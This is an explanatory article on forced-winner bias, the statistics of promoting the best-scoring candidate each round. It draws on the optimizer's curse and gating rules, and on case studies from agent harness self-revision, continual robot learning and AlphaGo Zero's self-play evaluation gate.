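# Forced-winner bias: what happens when every evaluation round must promote a candidate

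## Forced promotion and the statistics of picking a winner

Forced-winner bias is the harm that results when a selection process must replace the version in use after every round of testing, even if no candidate is better. In many AI pipelines, a team starts each round with the version it already uses, the incumbent. It produces one or more candidates to replace the incumbent, scores them on a finite set of test items, and promotes the one that scored best. The candidates may be checkpoints (copies of a model from different points in its training), hyperparameter settings (choices, such as the learning rate, that a team makes before training), sampled answers to a question, product variants, or edits that an AI agent has made to its own code.

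Promoting the top scorer helps guard against picking one of the weaker candidates, but it offers no protection when every candidate is worse than the incumbent. A high score doesn't prove that the winner is an improvement either, because scores on a finite test always include some luck, and the top scorer's luck was probably better than average. How much a team should worry depends mostly on whether its average proposal helps or hurts, and on how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences.

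### Four ways to end a round

Suppose a round has K candidates. A candidate's true effect is its performance minus the incumbent's over all the cases the system will face. The team observes only the measured effect, which is the same difference on the test items.

The team can accept a single new version regardless of its score, or it can make K candidates and promote the best of them without considering the incumbent. Both are forms of forced promotion, because a new version always replaces the incumbent. A more cautious team can use a gate. Keep-if-better promotes the top candidate only if its measured effect is above zero, while other gates require a minimum margin or a pass on a statistical test. Gates make abstention possible, meaning that a round can end with the incumbent still in place.

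The marketing researchers Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, similarly distinguish "champion-challenger" experiments, where an existing treatment is the default, from "pick-the-best" experiments, where there is no default and the aim is to deploy the best available treatment. Forced promotion treats a champion-challenger problem as a pick-the-best one by ignoring the existing default.

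Two things can go wrong, and they call for different remedies. The team's log can show a larger gain than users will see, and the system itself can get worse. Either can happen without the other. A team that accepts one untested version each round may accurately record its system's decline, while a team that picks the best of many good candidates will overstate its progress even though the system is improving substantially.

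The standard measure of the second harm is regret. Berman and colleagues define it as the true mean of the best treatment minus the true mean of the one chosen, so it depends only on which option is chosen, not on its score. They also prove an identity that ties regret to two versions of the reporting error. If a pipeline has an incumbent, the regret calculation should include it among the available options, because leaving it out would make forced promotion look better than it is.

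### Why the top score is too high

The winner's score can be biased upward even when the test has no flaw. Suppose every option's score is right on average. The winner's score is at least as high as the truly best option's score, or the truly best option would have won. The winner's true value is at most the truly best option's true value. So the winner's score exceeds its own true value by at least the error in the truly best option's score. That error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof and a more familiar example, that the best grade out of n exams will tend to come from the upper tail.

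The idea has had several names. In 1984 J. R. Harrison and J. G. March wrote of "postdecision surprise", the gap between what a decision-maker expected from a choice and what it delivered. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the highest estimate should expect that surprise to be a disappointment, and gave the effect that name. The title seems to have mattered, since an article with much the same analysis came out a year after Smith and Winkler's under a drier title and drew three citations in twenty years, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post by one of its co-authors. "Winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. People in machine learning now use both terms for the same thing, and here "winner's curse" means the tendency of the best-scoring candidate's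 score to exceed its true value.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, which Ben-Haim reproduces, all the options are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. Each added option increases the bias, but by less than the one before.

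Equal options are the worst case. If one option really is much better than the others it will usually win, and an option that wins regardless of its luck has a score that is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original article, give figures for three options whose true values sit a distance Δ apart, in units of the error's standard deviation:

| Δ | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the truly best |
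|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

A mistake in the original simulation made the bias appear to fade much faster (0.22 instead of 0.54 at Δ = 1), and copies of the wrong figures still circulate. More generally, *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that when K models share one validation set, true differences between them can only reduce the expected excess of the top score over the best model's true mean. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) corrects for the bias with a confidence interval for the winner that widens when there are many close rivals and approaches the ordinary, uncorrected interval as the winner's lead grows.

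The bias also shrinks when the options share errors. Suppose two equally good options have scores that are each equally likely to be too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's score is too high 75% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one score is too high. If the errors are always the same, the winner's score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it is right on average.

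### A Gaussian model of one round

Hu and Tang (2026) combine these elements in a model of a single round in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They built it for loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps what scores better, but the algebra doesn't depend on that setting.

The candidates' true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The mean μ is the proposal bias, and it is negative when the typical proposal does harm. Each measured effect equals the true effect plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation e. If the errors are independent of the true effects, the measured effects have variance σ² = s² + e². Real differences between candidates account for a fraction h² = s²/σ² of that variance. Animal breeders call h² heritability, the fraction of a prize animal's advantage that it can be expected to pass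 on.

Three steps give the result.

The winner's measured effect is the highest of K, and it averages μ + σκ_K. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured effects, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16.

Only a fraction h² of any measured advantage over the average candidate is real. The rest is luck, which will not recur on new items. The winner's true effect therefore averages μ + h²σκ_K, which is also the average true change in the system per forced round.

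Subtracting one from the other leaves the overstatement, (1 − h²)σκ_K.

Forced promotion does harm on average when

μ + h²σκ_K < 0.

The apparent gain from choosing the best of K candidates is part real and part luck, in the proportion s² to e², because h²σ = s²/σ and (1 − h²)σ = e²/σ. When the true differences between candidates are smaller than the noise, most of that gain is luck. The overstatement does not depend on the proposal bias μ, so a small overstatement is not evidence that promotions are doing good.

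The noise depends on the number of test items and how often the candidate and the incumbent differ on them. Hu and Tang note that when both answer the same items, only those on which exactly one succeeds affect the difference in their scores. If the two differ on 10% of items, e is about 8 percentage points with 16 items, about 4 with about 60, and about 2 with 256.

The model also yields the best gate for a single round. For a candidate with measured effect m, the expected true effect is μ + h²(m − μ). Promotion pays when that is positive, which happens when

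m > −μe²/s².

This is the Bayes threshold. Keep-if-better uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average proposal is neutral. A conventional significance test uses a fixed multiple of e, regardless of μ and s. But a team has to know μ and s to use the Bayes threshold, which is calculated only one round ahead and so doesn't account for how a promotion affects later proposals.

### A worked example

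Let K = 4, and let s = 2, e = 4 and μ = −3 percentage points, with independent noise and fresh test items each round. Then σ² = 4 + 16 = 20, so σ ≈ 4.47 and h² = 0.2. The typical proposal loses 3 points, and about one in fifteen is a true improvement.

When the best of four candidates must be promoted, the winner's measured effect averages −3 + 1.03 × 4.47 ≈ +1.6 points, but its true effect averages −3 + 0.2 × 1.03 × 4.47 ≈ −2.1 points. The measurement therefore overstates the winner's effect by an average of 3.7 points, so over repeated rounds the log shows steady progress while the system gets worse.

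Keep-if-better reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. Each candidate has a 75% chance of measuring at or below zero. All four do so in about 31% of rounds, so the team promotes a candidate in the other 69%. The true change averages −1.2 points across all rounds. Promoted candidates measure +3.2 points on average, better than before, but their true change averages about −1.8. The overstatement per promotion rises from 3.7 points to about 5 because requiring a result above zero excludes rounds with poor luck. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) names this effect and shows that overvaluation appears whenever someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold, even when it has no rivals. Hu and Tang give an example with a single candidate that is truly worse by one standard deviation of the noise. Its measurement error averages zero before any decision,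 but about 1.53 standard deviations once it has been accepted.

A one-sided 5% test puts the bar at 1.64 × 4 ≈ 6.6 points. About 6% of rounds then end in a promotion, and these promotions still make the system worse by about three-quarters of a point each, because good proposals are so rare that most of those that pass are bad ones that scored well by luck. The nominal 5% error rate also does not hold here, because the team tests the best of four candidates. If all four were identical to the incumbent and their noise were independent, at least one would pass in about 19% of rounds.

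The Bayes threshold is 3 × 16/4 = 12 points. A candidate clears it about once in 600 rounds, so it makes more sense to stop and find a better source of proposals.

| Rule | Rounds with a promotion, μ = −3 | Average measured gain per promotion, μ = −3 | True change per round, μ = −3 | True change per round, μ = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept one new version | 100% | −3.0 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Promote the best of four | 100% | +1.6 | −2.1 | +3.9 |
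| Keep-if-better, four candidates | 69% | +3.2 | −1.2 | +3.9 |
| 5% test, four candidates | 6% | +8.2 | −0.05 | +2.6 |
| Bayes threshold, four candidates | 0.2% | +13.2 | about 0 | +3.9 |

Regret is the gap between the best available option and the one chosen. With μ = −3, the best of the five options (the four candidates and the incumbent) is on average only 0.2 points better than the incumbent, so a team that never promoted anything would have an average regret of 0.2 points a round. Average regret is 1.4 points under keep-if-better and 2.3 points under forced promotion.

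Under forced promotion, correcting the estimates would not change which candidate is promoted. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to pull each estimate toward a prior expectation, which in the example would correct the winner's estimate from +1.6 to −2.1. But the adjustment shrinks all four estimates by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The correction can affect the outcome only if the team is free to keep the incumbent.

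### What more testing and more candidates can do

Adding test items reduces noise. In the example, this makes the reported change more accurate but doesn't stop the decline. As e falls toward zero, the overstatement vanishes and the true change approaches −3 + 1.03 × 2 ≈ −0.9 points a round. The best of four mostly harmful proposals is usually still harmful, and a team with a perfect test would knowingly install it if it had to promote one. Under a keep-if-better rule, a team with a perfect test would never lose anything.

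More candidates help less than they seem to. Going from four to sixteen raises the average measured gain from +1.6 to +4.9 points, while the true change improves only from −2.1 to −1.4. The measured improvement is five times the true one because 1/h² = 5. Breaking even would take more than a thousand candidates a round. Increasing the variety of candidates helps more than increasing their number. If s were 4 instead of 2, with the same noise and the same average harm, forced promotion of the best of four would nearly break even, at about −0.1 points.

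The assumption of independent noise is the most artificial part of the example. When all the candidates are compared with the same incumbent on the same items, a low score for the incumbent due to chance makes every candidate look better. Hu and Tang give this shared error its own term. It doesn't change how the candidates rank against each other, so only the private noise contributes to the winner's curse. In their runs, private noise made up roughly half of the error variance. Splitting the example's noise evenly between shared and private parts cuts the overstatement from 3.7 points to 2.4 and the true loss from 2.1 to 1.8. The shared part does matter under keep-if-better, because it shifts all the candidates' scores together relative to the zero bar.

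Over many rounds, the outcome depends on where candidates come from. If each candidate is an edit of the current incumbent and μ stays at −3, the losses accumulate. Over ten forced rounds, the log would show a gain of about 16 points while the system lost about 21. Comparing the first and last versions on fresh items would reveal the discrepancy, but the round-by-round log never includes that comparison. The damage is smaller if every candidate is an independent draw from a fixed pool, such as a new training run from scratch. After any forced round, the system is the top scorer of four fresh draws, however good its predecessor was. The team loses the incumbent's advantage once, and the system then stays around the same level.

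Keep-if-better can also drift downward. Hu and Tang prove this for the extreme case in which all candidates are equally harmful (s = 0) and the items are fresh each time. Performance then falls each round by |μ| times the probability of a promotion, even though every promotion shows a positive measured gain. With the example's other numbers, 64% of rounds end in a promotion and performance falls by 1.9 points a round.

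### The sign of the proposal bias

So far μ has been negative, which is generally to be expected in a mature system. Rasmusen's *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (1992) studies a manager who must use a noisy estimate to decide whether to replace a current policy with a new one. The current policy was chosen because it looked better than the alternatives, so on average it beats a random draw from the pool of new ideas. The paper's formula for the acceptance threshold is the same as the Bayes threshold above. If the current policy is worth 100, the average new one is worth 90, and the values of new policies and the measurement error both have standard deviations of 15, a new policy should measure at least 110 before the manager adopts it. As the current policy improves, the average new one falls further behind it and the threshold should rise. A pipeline may well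 start with a positive μ, when the incumbent is a rough first draft, and end with a negative one.

Rasmusen assumes that the value of the current policy is known. If it were as uncertain as the estimates for new policies, he notes, the case for a higher bar would disappear, because the incumbent's figure would be as suspect as the candidates'. This limits how far the argument applies to AI pipelines, where the incumbent's score often comes from the same small test that got it promoted. A good score last round does not justify a higher bar by itself, but separate evidence that proposals tend to do harm can. Such evidence could come from a pilot that scores many proposals on a large held-out set (items not used in choosing).

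Pulling a measured effect toward the average is safe when the distributions are normal, but not always when they are skewed. Rasmusen constructs a skewed distribution of new policies for which the best estimate of the true value is further from the average than the measurement is. Real proposals can be skewed in the other direction, with an occasional catastrophe, as Hu and Tang found with rewritten instructions.

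When μ is positive, the advice reverses. In Rasmusen's table, if the current policy is worth 100 and the average new one is worth 110, the threshold for adopting a new policy drops to 90 for a measurement error of 15 and to 29 for an error of 40. The noisier the test, the less a bad result should count against a newcomer from a good pool. Rasmusen adds that a manager does better still to adopt a fresh, untested policy than one that measured below the pool's average. In the worked example with μ = +3, the Bayes threshold is −12, so the team should promote the top candidate unless it measured more than 12 points worse than the incumbent, which practically never happens. Forced promotion and keep-if-better both gain about 3.9 points a round, while the 5% test gains only 2.6.

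The harm a gate can do is easier to see when there is only one new version per round. With μ = +3, unconditional acceptance gains 3 points a round. Keep-if-better gains only about 2.5 because it rejects a quarter of the new versions, most of them real improvements that scored poorly by chance.

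## A robot agent whose every revision was accepted

The simplest form of forced promotion is to accept one new version each round, whatever it scores. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this by having one AI agent repeatedly revise the software around another that controlled a robot. They kept every revision in some runs and only those that beat the incumbent in others. The robot agent's success fell when they kept every revision. Keeping only the winners made it clearly better at unfamiliar tasks, but only if they based each decision on 100 attempts.

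### The harness and the loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, controls a simulated robot arm through a visual interface that Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed for this purpose in *VIA*. Codex runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model with no robot training. It looks at a picture of the scene, moves a virtual gripper with a few simple tools, and checks the updated picture. When the position looks right, it sends the arm's gripper there. It repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of time, and the simulator records a success or failure.

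The harness is everything between the model and the robot. It includes the prompt and operating guide, the tools and their limits (such as how far one call may move the gripper), what the agent sees after each call, and the rules for checking and ending an attempt. All of this is text and code, so another agent can edit it. Wei and colleagues had the same model do this in a separate session, which they call the optimizer agent. The simulator, the success detectors and the model that runs the robot never change.

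In each round, the optimizer agent reads the full record of a batch of rollouts (attempts at a task), identifies one general cause of failure, and makes one change to the harness. The revised harness then runs on the same cases as its predecessor. A case is a task plus a random seed that sets the objects' starting positions. The training cases come from ten tabletop tasks, and the batch is 5, 10, 20 or 100 rollouts. The held-out set is 100 rollouts on ten other tasks, which the optimizer agent never sees.

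Unconditional acceptance always makes the revised harness the base for the next round. The alternative, which Wei and colleagues call Champion–Challenger selection, replaces the current harness only if the revised one succeeds on strictly more cases. This is keep-if-better with one candidate per round.

| Rollouts per round | Training success, every revision accepted | Training success, keep-if-better | Promotions in 30 rounds, keep-if-better | Held-out success, keep-if-better |
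|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% → 0% | 20% → 40% | 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 30% → 10% | 30% → 70% | 3 | 54% |
| 20 | 40% → 15% | 40% → 55% | 2 | 51% |
| 100 | 42% → 38% | 41% → 60% | 8 | 67% |

The original, hand-written harness scored 51% on the held-out tasks.

With 100 rollouts and no gate, training success rose from 42% to 47% by round 5, dropped to 34% by round 8 and ended at 38% in round 10. The runs with smaller batches lasted 20 rounds and fell further.

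The 100-rollout decline could be noise. If rollouts were independent, each with a 41% chance of success, a score out of 100 would have a standard error of about 5 points. Over eleven evaluations of an unchanged harness, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 15 points, and the actual gap was 13. Real noise is probably somewhat smaller, because some cases almost always succeed and others almost always fail. The smaller runs show a more consistent decline, though each has very few rollouts. Together they fell from 13 successes in 35 rollouts to 4 in 35.

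### Why bad edits pile up

Because every revision was accepted, lucky scores could not have affected which ones stayed in the harness. Wei and colleagues' explanation, that the decline came from revisions that were kept after scoring well on a lucky batch, therefore can't be quite right. With one candidate and no gate, the break-even condition depends on whether the average revision helps or hurts, and the downward trend suggests that it hurt.

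Each revision builds on the previous one, so a harmful instruction remains until a later revision happens to remove it. The optimizer agent makes only one change per round, so a round spent repairing old damage brings no new progress. The average loss per round can also be too small to notice. A fall from 42% to 38% over ten rounds is 0.4 points a round, while the difference between two scores out of 100 has a standard error of up to 7 points. Someone checking each round's score could not have told which edits were harmful.

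Edits that each help on their own can also do harm together. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that two such edits may conflict in one harness, for example if both change the same rule for retrying a failed step.

There is similar evidence from software agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of past versions to build on. With the archive, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. An agent that always edited its latest working version made very little progress, because one poor edit made later improvements harder.

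A strict gate might also discard versions that would have led to better ones. The best agent in the archive had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. A keep-if-better rule would have discarded both, along with all their descendants, including the best agent. An archive can keep such versions because keeping them doesn't require putting them into use or building only on them.

Accepting a bad update does less damage when later candidates don't inherit its weights. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-COP, a robot system that retrains the neural network controlling its movements on data from its own attempts. Every candidate starts from the same original network. Across ten simulated tasks, held-out success was 64.8% with no retraining, 65.8% with retraining on a fixed schedule and automatic adoption,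 and 73.8% when the system tested each candidate before adopting it. Automatic adoption therefore missed most of the possible gain but didn't lower overall success. On one task, returning a misplaced object, success was 92% without retraining and 50% with automatic adoption. The 8-point advantage over the fixed schedule can't be attributed to testing alone, because Robo-COP also chooses when to retrain.

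A chain of untested edits doesn't always lead to disaster, at least over a few rounds. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran a similar loop on 89 command-line tasks. In one experiment, the optimizing agent saw no test results, and the researchers used its last revision. Average success across three models was 67.4%, against 68.2% for the starting harness. GPT-5.4 dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%, while the other two models gained between 1 and 2 points. That loop made only four revisions, so errors had less time to build up.

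### Keeping the incumbent with too few rollouts

Keep-if-better did not make small batches reliable. With five rollouts, a candidate was promoted in round 3 for raising the training score from 20% to 40%, a difference of one success. No later candidate beat it. On the held-out tasks, the promoted harness scored 47%, below the original's 51%.

The promotion may well have been pure luck. For the unconditional campaign, Wei and colleagues reran the original harness on the same five cases. It scored 40%, and the promoted revision had done no better.

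A 4-point drop on 100 held-out rollouts is within the noise. But Wei and colleagues also tested four other harnesses from that campaign, and all five scored below the original, with an average of 44.6% and a low of 35%. The campaign with ten rollouts produced the harness with the highest training score, 70%, but it scored only 54% on the held-out tasks. With so few cases, an edit that fixes two or three particular situations looks like a major advance.

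This problem also occurs outside robotics. Wang and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose among them, and tested the chosen harness on another 34. The average gain was zero. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) compares several methods of evolving harnesses, and two of them scored below the starting harness in half of 24 held-out comparisons, by up to about ten points.

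Larger batches make each promotion decision more accurate and also show the optimizer agent more failures to learn from. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so more accurate promotion decisions may explain only part of the difference between 47% and 67%.

### An incumbent's score is a record high

The rise from 41% to 60% in training overstates the improvement because winners' scores are biased upward. When a revision wins, the loop stores its score and doesn't measure the revision again, so the incumbent's training score is always the highest so far.

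If none of the 30 revisions had any effect and every rollout had a 41% chance of success, the best of 31 evaluations would still average about 51%. So luck alone could produce roughly half of the 19-point gain. It would also produce about three promotions in 30 rounds, since random scores keep setting new records, though less and less often. The campaign with 100 rollouts had eight promotions, which points to real improvement. The smaller campaigns had one, three and two, about what chance would give.

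Storing the record score helps limit the downward drift that can occur under a keep-if-better rule when every comparison uses fresh scores. After a lucky win, later candidates must beat an inflated score, so false promotions become rarer.

The drawback is that real improvements get rejected too. If an incumbent has a true success rate of 55% but a stored score of 60%, a candidate with a true rate of 58% would beat that score only about three times in ten. If the loop measured the incumbent again each round, the same candidate would win almost two times in three.

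In the 100-rollout campaign, 22 of 30 revisions failed to beat the incumbent. About 27 would have failed if no revision had made any difference, so the count does not by itself support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that most of the optimizer agent's proposals would have made things worse.

### How well the experiment compares the two rules

Wei and colleagues are probably right that accepting everything was the worse policy, but their evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest, because the comparison is based on training scores. All 20 evolved harnesses tested on held-out tasks came from keep-if-better campaigns, so nobody knows how the unconditional ones would have done there. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, cites the experiment as showing the effect of the gate itself, but it presents the decline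 in training scores under unconditional acceptance alongside the rise from 51% to 67% on held-out tasks.

Each combination of rule and batch size also had only one campaign, so a single unlucky early edit could have shaped all the rounds that followed. Wei and colleagues stopped the unconditional campaigns after 10 or 20 rounds, once the downward trend seemed clear to them, so those campaigns had no chance to recover. The others got 30 rounds, and the extra time mattered. In the 100-rollout campaign under the other rule, six of the eight promotions came after round 10.

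Under keep-if-better, the optimizer agent could also see why its recent proposals had failed, which helped it avoid repeating them. Unconditional acceptance provided no such feedback because it rejected nothing, so some of the benefit of keep-if-better may have come from the feedback.

On the held-out tasks, the harnesses that the gate promoted averaged 54.0% and those it rejected averaged 50.9%. This small gap may reflect which campaigns the harnesses came from rather than the gate's choices. The published averages are consistent only if the 20 harnesses split evenly into ten promoted and ten rejected. The three smaller campaigns had only six promotions in total, so at least four of the promoted harnesses and at most one of the rejected ones came from the 100-rollout campaign, where the average was 61.0%. If every harness had scored its own campaign's average, the promoted group would have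 led by about 5 points, more than its actual lead of 3.1.

This is a weak test because a rejected harness is the incumbent plus one edit, so it keeps most of the incumbent's quality. A gate could look almost useless in this comparison and still prevent a lot of damage over 30 rounds.

The 16-point held-out gain with 100 rollouts is much better evidence that the loop can work. Its standard error is at most 7 points, and the held-out tasks were not used to choose the winner. None of the five harnesses tested from that campaign scored below the original.

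A shorter campaign in a simulated kitchen also produced real improvements. The original harness, designed for tabletop tasks, succeeded in only 2 of 100 rollouts. The first revision raised that to 26 and the second to 37. The gate rejected the next two, which scored 28 and 33. There was no held-out set, but Wei and colleagues later ran the original and the winner on the same cases with a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. The original scored 37 and the winner 83. These were new rollouts, so luck during promotion can't explain the difference.

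The kitchen result provides little evidence about the choice of rule, though. The first two revisions were the successful ones, and unconditional acceptance would have kept them too, so the gate made no difference until the third round. The starting harness failed 98% of the time, so almost any sensible change was likely to help.

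## Continual learning and self-play, where always accepting the update can work

Accepting every update sometimes works much better than testing each one first, and the best evidence for this comes from continual learning and self-play. In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another, and learning a new task can erase its ability to do an earlier one. In self-play, a program improves at a game by training on games it plays against itself.

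### A simulated robot that learns ten pushes

*When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) compares several update rules on a very simple simulated robot. The robot gets one push to move an object a given distance, and it succeeds if the object stops within 0.06 units of the target. The ten tasks differ in how easily the object slides. The robot sets the strength of its push by multiplying the target distance by a coefficient, which is the sum of a number shared by all tasks and an offset specific to each task. The robot starts out trained on two tasks. The other eight arrive one at a time, each with 32 demonstrations.

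Plain fine-tuning fits the coefficient to the new task's demonstrations while changing the robot's parameters as little as possible. This puts half of the correction into the shared parameter, which changes the push on every old task. A replay update fits the new demonstrations together with stored ones from earlier tasks, so a change that makes an old task worse also worsens the overall fit.

Some of the learners had a gate. In each round they had four candidates: two versions of fine-tuning, the replay update, and an update that changed only the new task's offset. A learned model of the pushes picked the most promising one, and the gate tested it in fresh trials. To pass, a candidate had to raise success on the new task by at least 5 percentage points over the incumbent and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier task compared with a stored reference policy.

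The gate computes a confidence interval for each of these differences. It accepts the candidate if every interval lies above its limit, rejects it if any interval lies entirely below, and otherwise defers. Rejection and deferral both leave the incumbent in place. The Hoeffding gate bases its intervals only on the range of possible outcomes, while the paired gate counts how often the two policies get different results on the same trial.

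Ma and Wu ran each rule 32 times and gave the gates a budget of 2,000 test trials per update. Final success is the average over all ten tasks.

| Rule | Updates adopted | Adopted updates that broke the contract | Missed opportunities | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | – | 100% | 31.4% |
| Always adopt fine-tuning | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
| Always adopt replay | 100% | 5.9% | 0% | 100% |
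| Adopt if the learned model approves | 87.1% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 98.4% |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 0% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | – | 100% | 31.4% |

A missed opportunity is a round in which at least one of the four candidates satisfied the contract but the learner adopted none that did. Ma and Wu count rounds rather than unused good candidates because a learner that adopts one of four good candidates has missed nothing. They could measure this exactly because the simulator needed little enough compute to check every candidate on 4,096 starting conditions per task.

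Unconditional acceptance produced both the best and the worst result in the table, so the quality of the proposals mattered more than the acceptance rule. Fine-tuning damaged an old task in 251 of 256 updates, and never updating would have worked about as well. The replay update broke the contract 15 times, but only because the gain on the new task was too small, and these false promotions did no harm.

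The gap between 100% and 59.6% doesn't measure the effect of the gate alone, because the gated learner did not always propose the replay update. The learner that relied on the learned model is a closer comparison. It picked candidates the same way as the paired gate but skipped the fresh trials. It reached 98.4%, and only six of its 223 updates did harm. In this setting, the trials prevented very little damage and lowered final success by almost 40 points. However, relying on the learned model worked well here and can work badly when the model is biased.

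### How the gates ran out of evidence

Suppose an update leaves an old skill exactly as it was. The two policies then get the same result on every trial, and the measured difference is zero. The Hoeffding gate still needs an interval narrow enough to rule out a 5-point loss. With n pairs of trials for each of m comparisons, the interval extends on either side of the measurement by

r = √(2 ln(2m/α) / n).

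Here α is the gate's permitted chance of error on this attempt. The total allowance is 5% over all attempts, and the first gets about 3%. With three comparisons (the new task and two old ones), r falls to 0.05 only when n reaches 4,229 pairs. Each pair takes two trials, so the three comparisons need 25,374 trials, but the budget was 2,000.

The bound is so hard to meet because it uses only the fact that each difference is −1, 0 or 1. It must therefore allow for policies that disagree constantly, even if the trials show no disagreement.

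The paired gate uses that information. If the new policy failed on 5% of trials where the old one succeeded, the chance of seeing no such failure in n trials would be 0.95ⁿ. The gate requires this chance to be below α/(4m), or about 0.0025, which takes 117 pairs with no such failure. Its advantage grows as the contract gets stricter. Halving the tolerated loss to 2.5 points roughly doubles the 117 but quadruples the 4,229.

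Even the paired gate soon ran out of trials. Each admission adds an old task to protect, and each new attempt gets a smaller share of the error allowance. After three admissions there are six comparisons, and 2,000 trials allow 166 pairs for each. By Ma and Wu's formula, even an update that left every old skill untouched would need at least 185 pairs per comparison. The gate could therefore admit about three updates per run, or 96 in total, and it admitted 95. Learning stopped halfway through the tasks because there were too few trials, although good proposals kept arriving.

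More trials per update would have solved most of this. In a separate test, Ma and Wu ran all the gates on the same sequence of 256 rounds, 233 of which contained an acceptable candidate. The paired gate admitted none with 200 trials per update, 81 with 2,000 and 229 with 20,000, and it had no violations. The Hoeffding gate admitted none at any of these trial counts, so it also admitted no harmful updates. A count of harmful updates therefore can't show by itself that a gate is any good.

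The simulator's conditions are close to ideal for replay. Every task has its own offset, so one setting can solve all ten, and the replay memory is large enough to keep every demonstration. The robot always knows which task it faces, and it needs no camera and no plan beyond a single push. The neural networks that control real robots share most of their parameters across tasks, so replay may protect old skills less well. Updates to such networks may also change the outcome of many old-task trials, and the paired gate would then need far more than 117 pairs. Ma and Wu's result shows that a statistically valid gate can do much worse than no gate, but provides little evidence of how often that happens in practice.

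### AlphaGo Zero's test and AlphaZero without it

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from self-play. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to look several moves ahead and pick a move. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner of the game.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which, after every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won at least 55% of them. This test is strict. A network exactly as strong as the incumbent would pass about 2.6% of the time, and a better one, with a 52% chance of winning each game, would pass only about one time in eight.

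AlphaGo Zero kept training its newest weights even when the gate rejected them. The gate only decided which network played the games used for training, so a rejection did less damage than it would in a loop where every candidate is an edit of the incumbent.

AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess and shogi, dropped the test. It keeps a single network, updates it continually and always uses the latest version for self-play (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). MuZero, which learns without being given the rules, does much the same, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

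AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. DeepMind changed several things besides removing the gate, so this result doesn't show that removing it helped. AlphaZero did not use the symmetry of the Go board to multiply its training data, and it used the same search settings for every game it learned instead of tuning them for each one. Its self-play ran on 5,000 specialised chips, and Tian and colleagues note that it used larger training batches and half as many search steps per move.

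The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Tian and colleagues, who rebuilt the system at Facebook. They trained one small network with AlphaGo Zero's gated procedure and another with AlphaZero's ungated one, for 12 hours each, and the ungated network won 100 games to none. But the procedures also differ in how they run self-play. In the gated version, the machines playing the games have to wait for one another, and they abandon unfinished games whenever a new network takes over. On Facebook's hardware, the ungated version produced more than five times as many self-play games in the same time, and Tian and colleagues attribute the result to this extra speed. The experiment therefore shows that stopping to test can greatly slow self-play, but not whether the test made good decisions.

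*Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General* (Wang, Emmerich and colleagues, 2019), a smaller study, varied how strict the gate was for a program learning to play Othello on a 6×6 board. The program learned more slowly when a new network had to win 70% of its test games to replace the old one, and it reached the highest rating with a threshold of 60%, ahead of 50%. Playing 100 test games instead of 20 made no significant difference to strength but lengthened training from 33.5 hours to 57.4. Each setting had only one run, and every run used a gate.

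West, Maire and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, trained programs both with and without a gate on a chess variant called Racing Kings. But they were studying the order in which a program learns the parts of a game, and did not compare the two procedures.

### What later projects chose

Without a clean experiment to go on, open projects made different choices. KataGo, a Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), kept a light gate that required a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one. An equally strong network passes slightly more than half the time, while one with a 40% chance of winning each game almost never does. The test used two of the 28 graphics processors in the main run. KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computing that Facebook's system used, but the gate's contribution is unknown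 because Wu's experiments removed six other techniques one at a time and never the gate.

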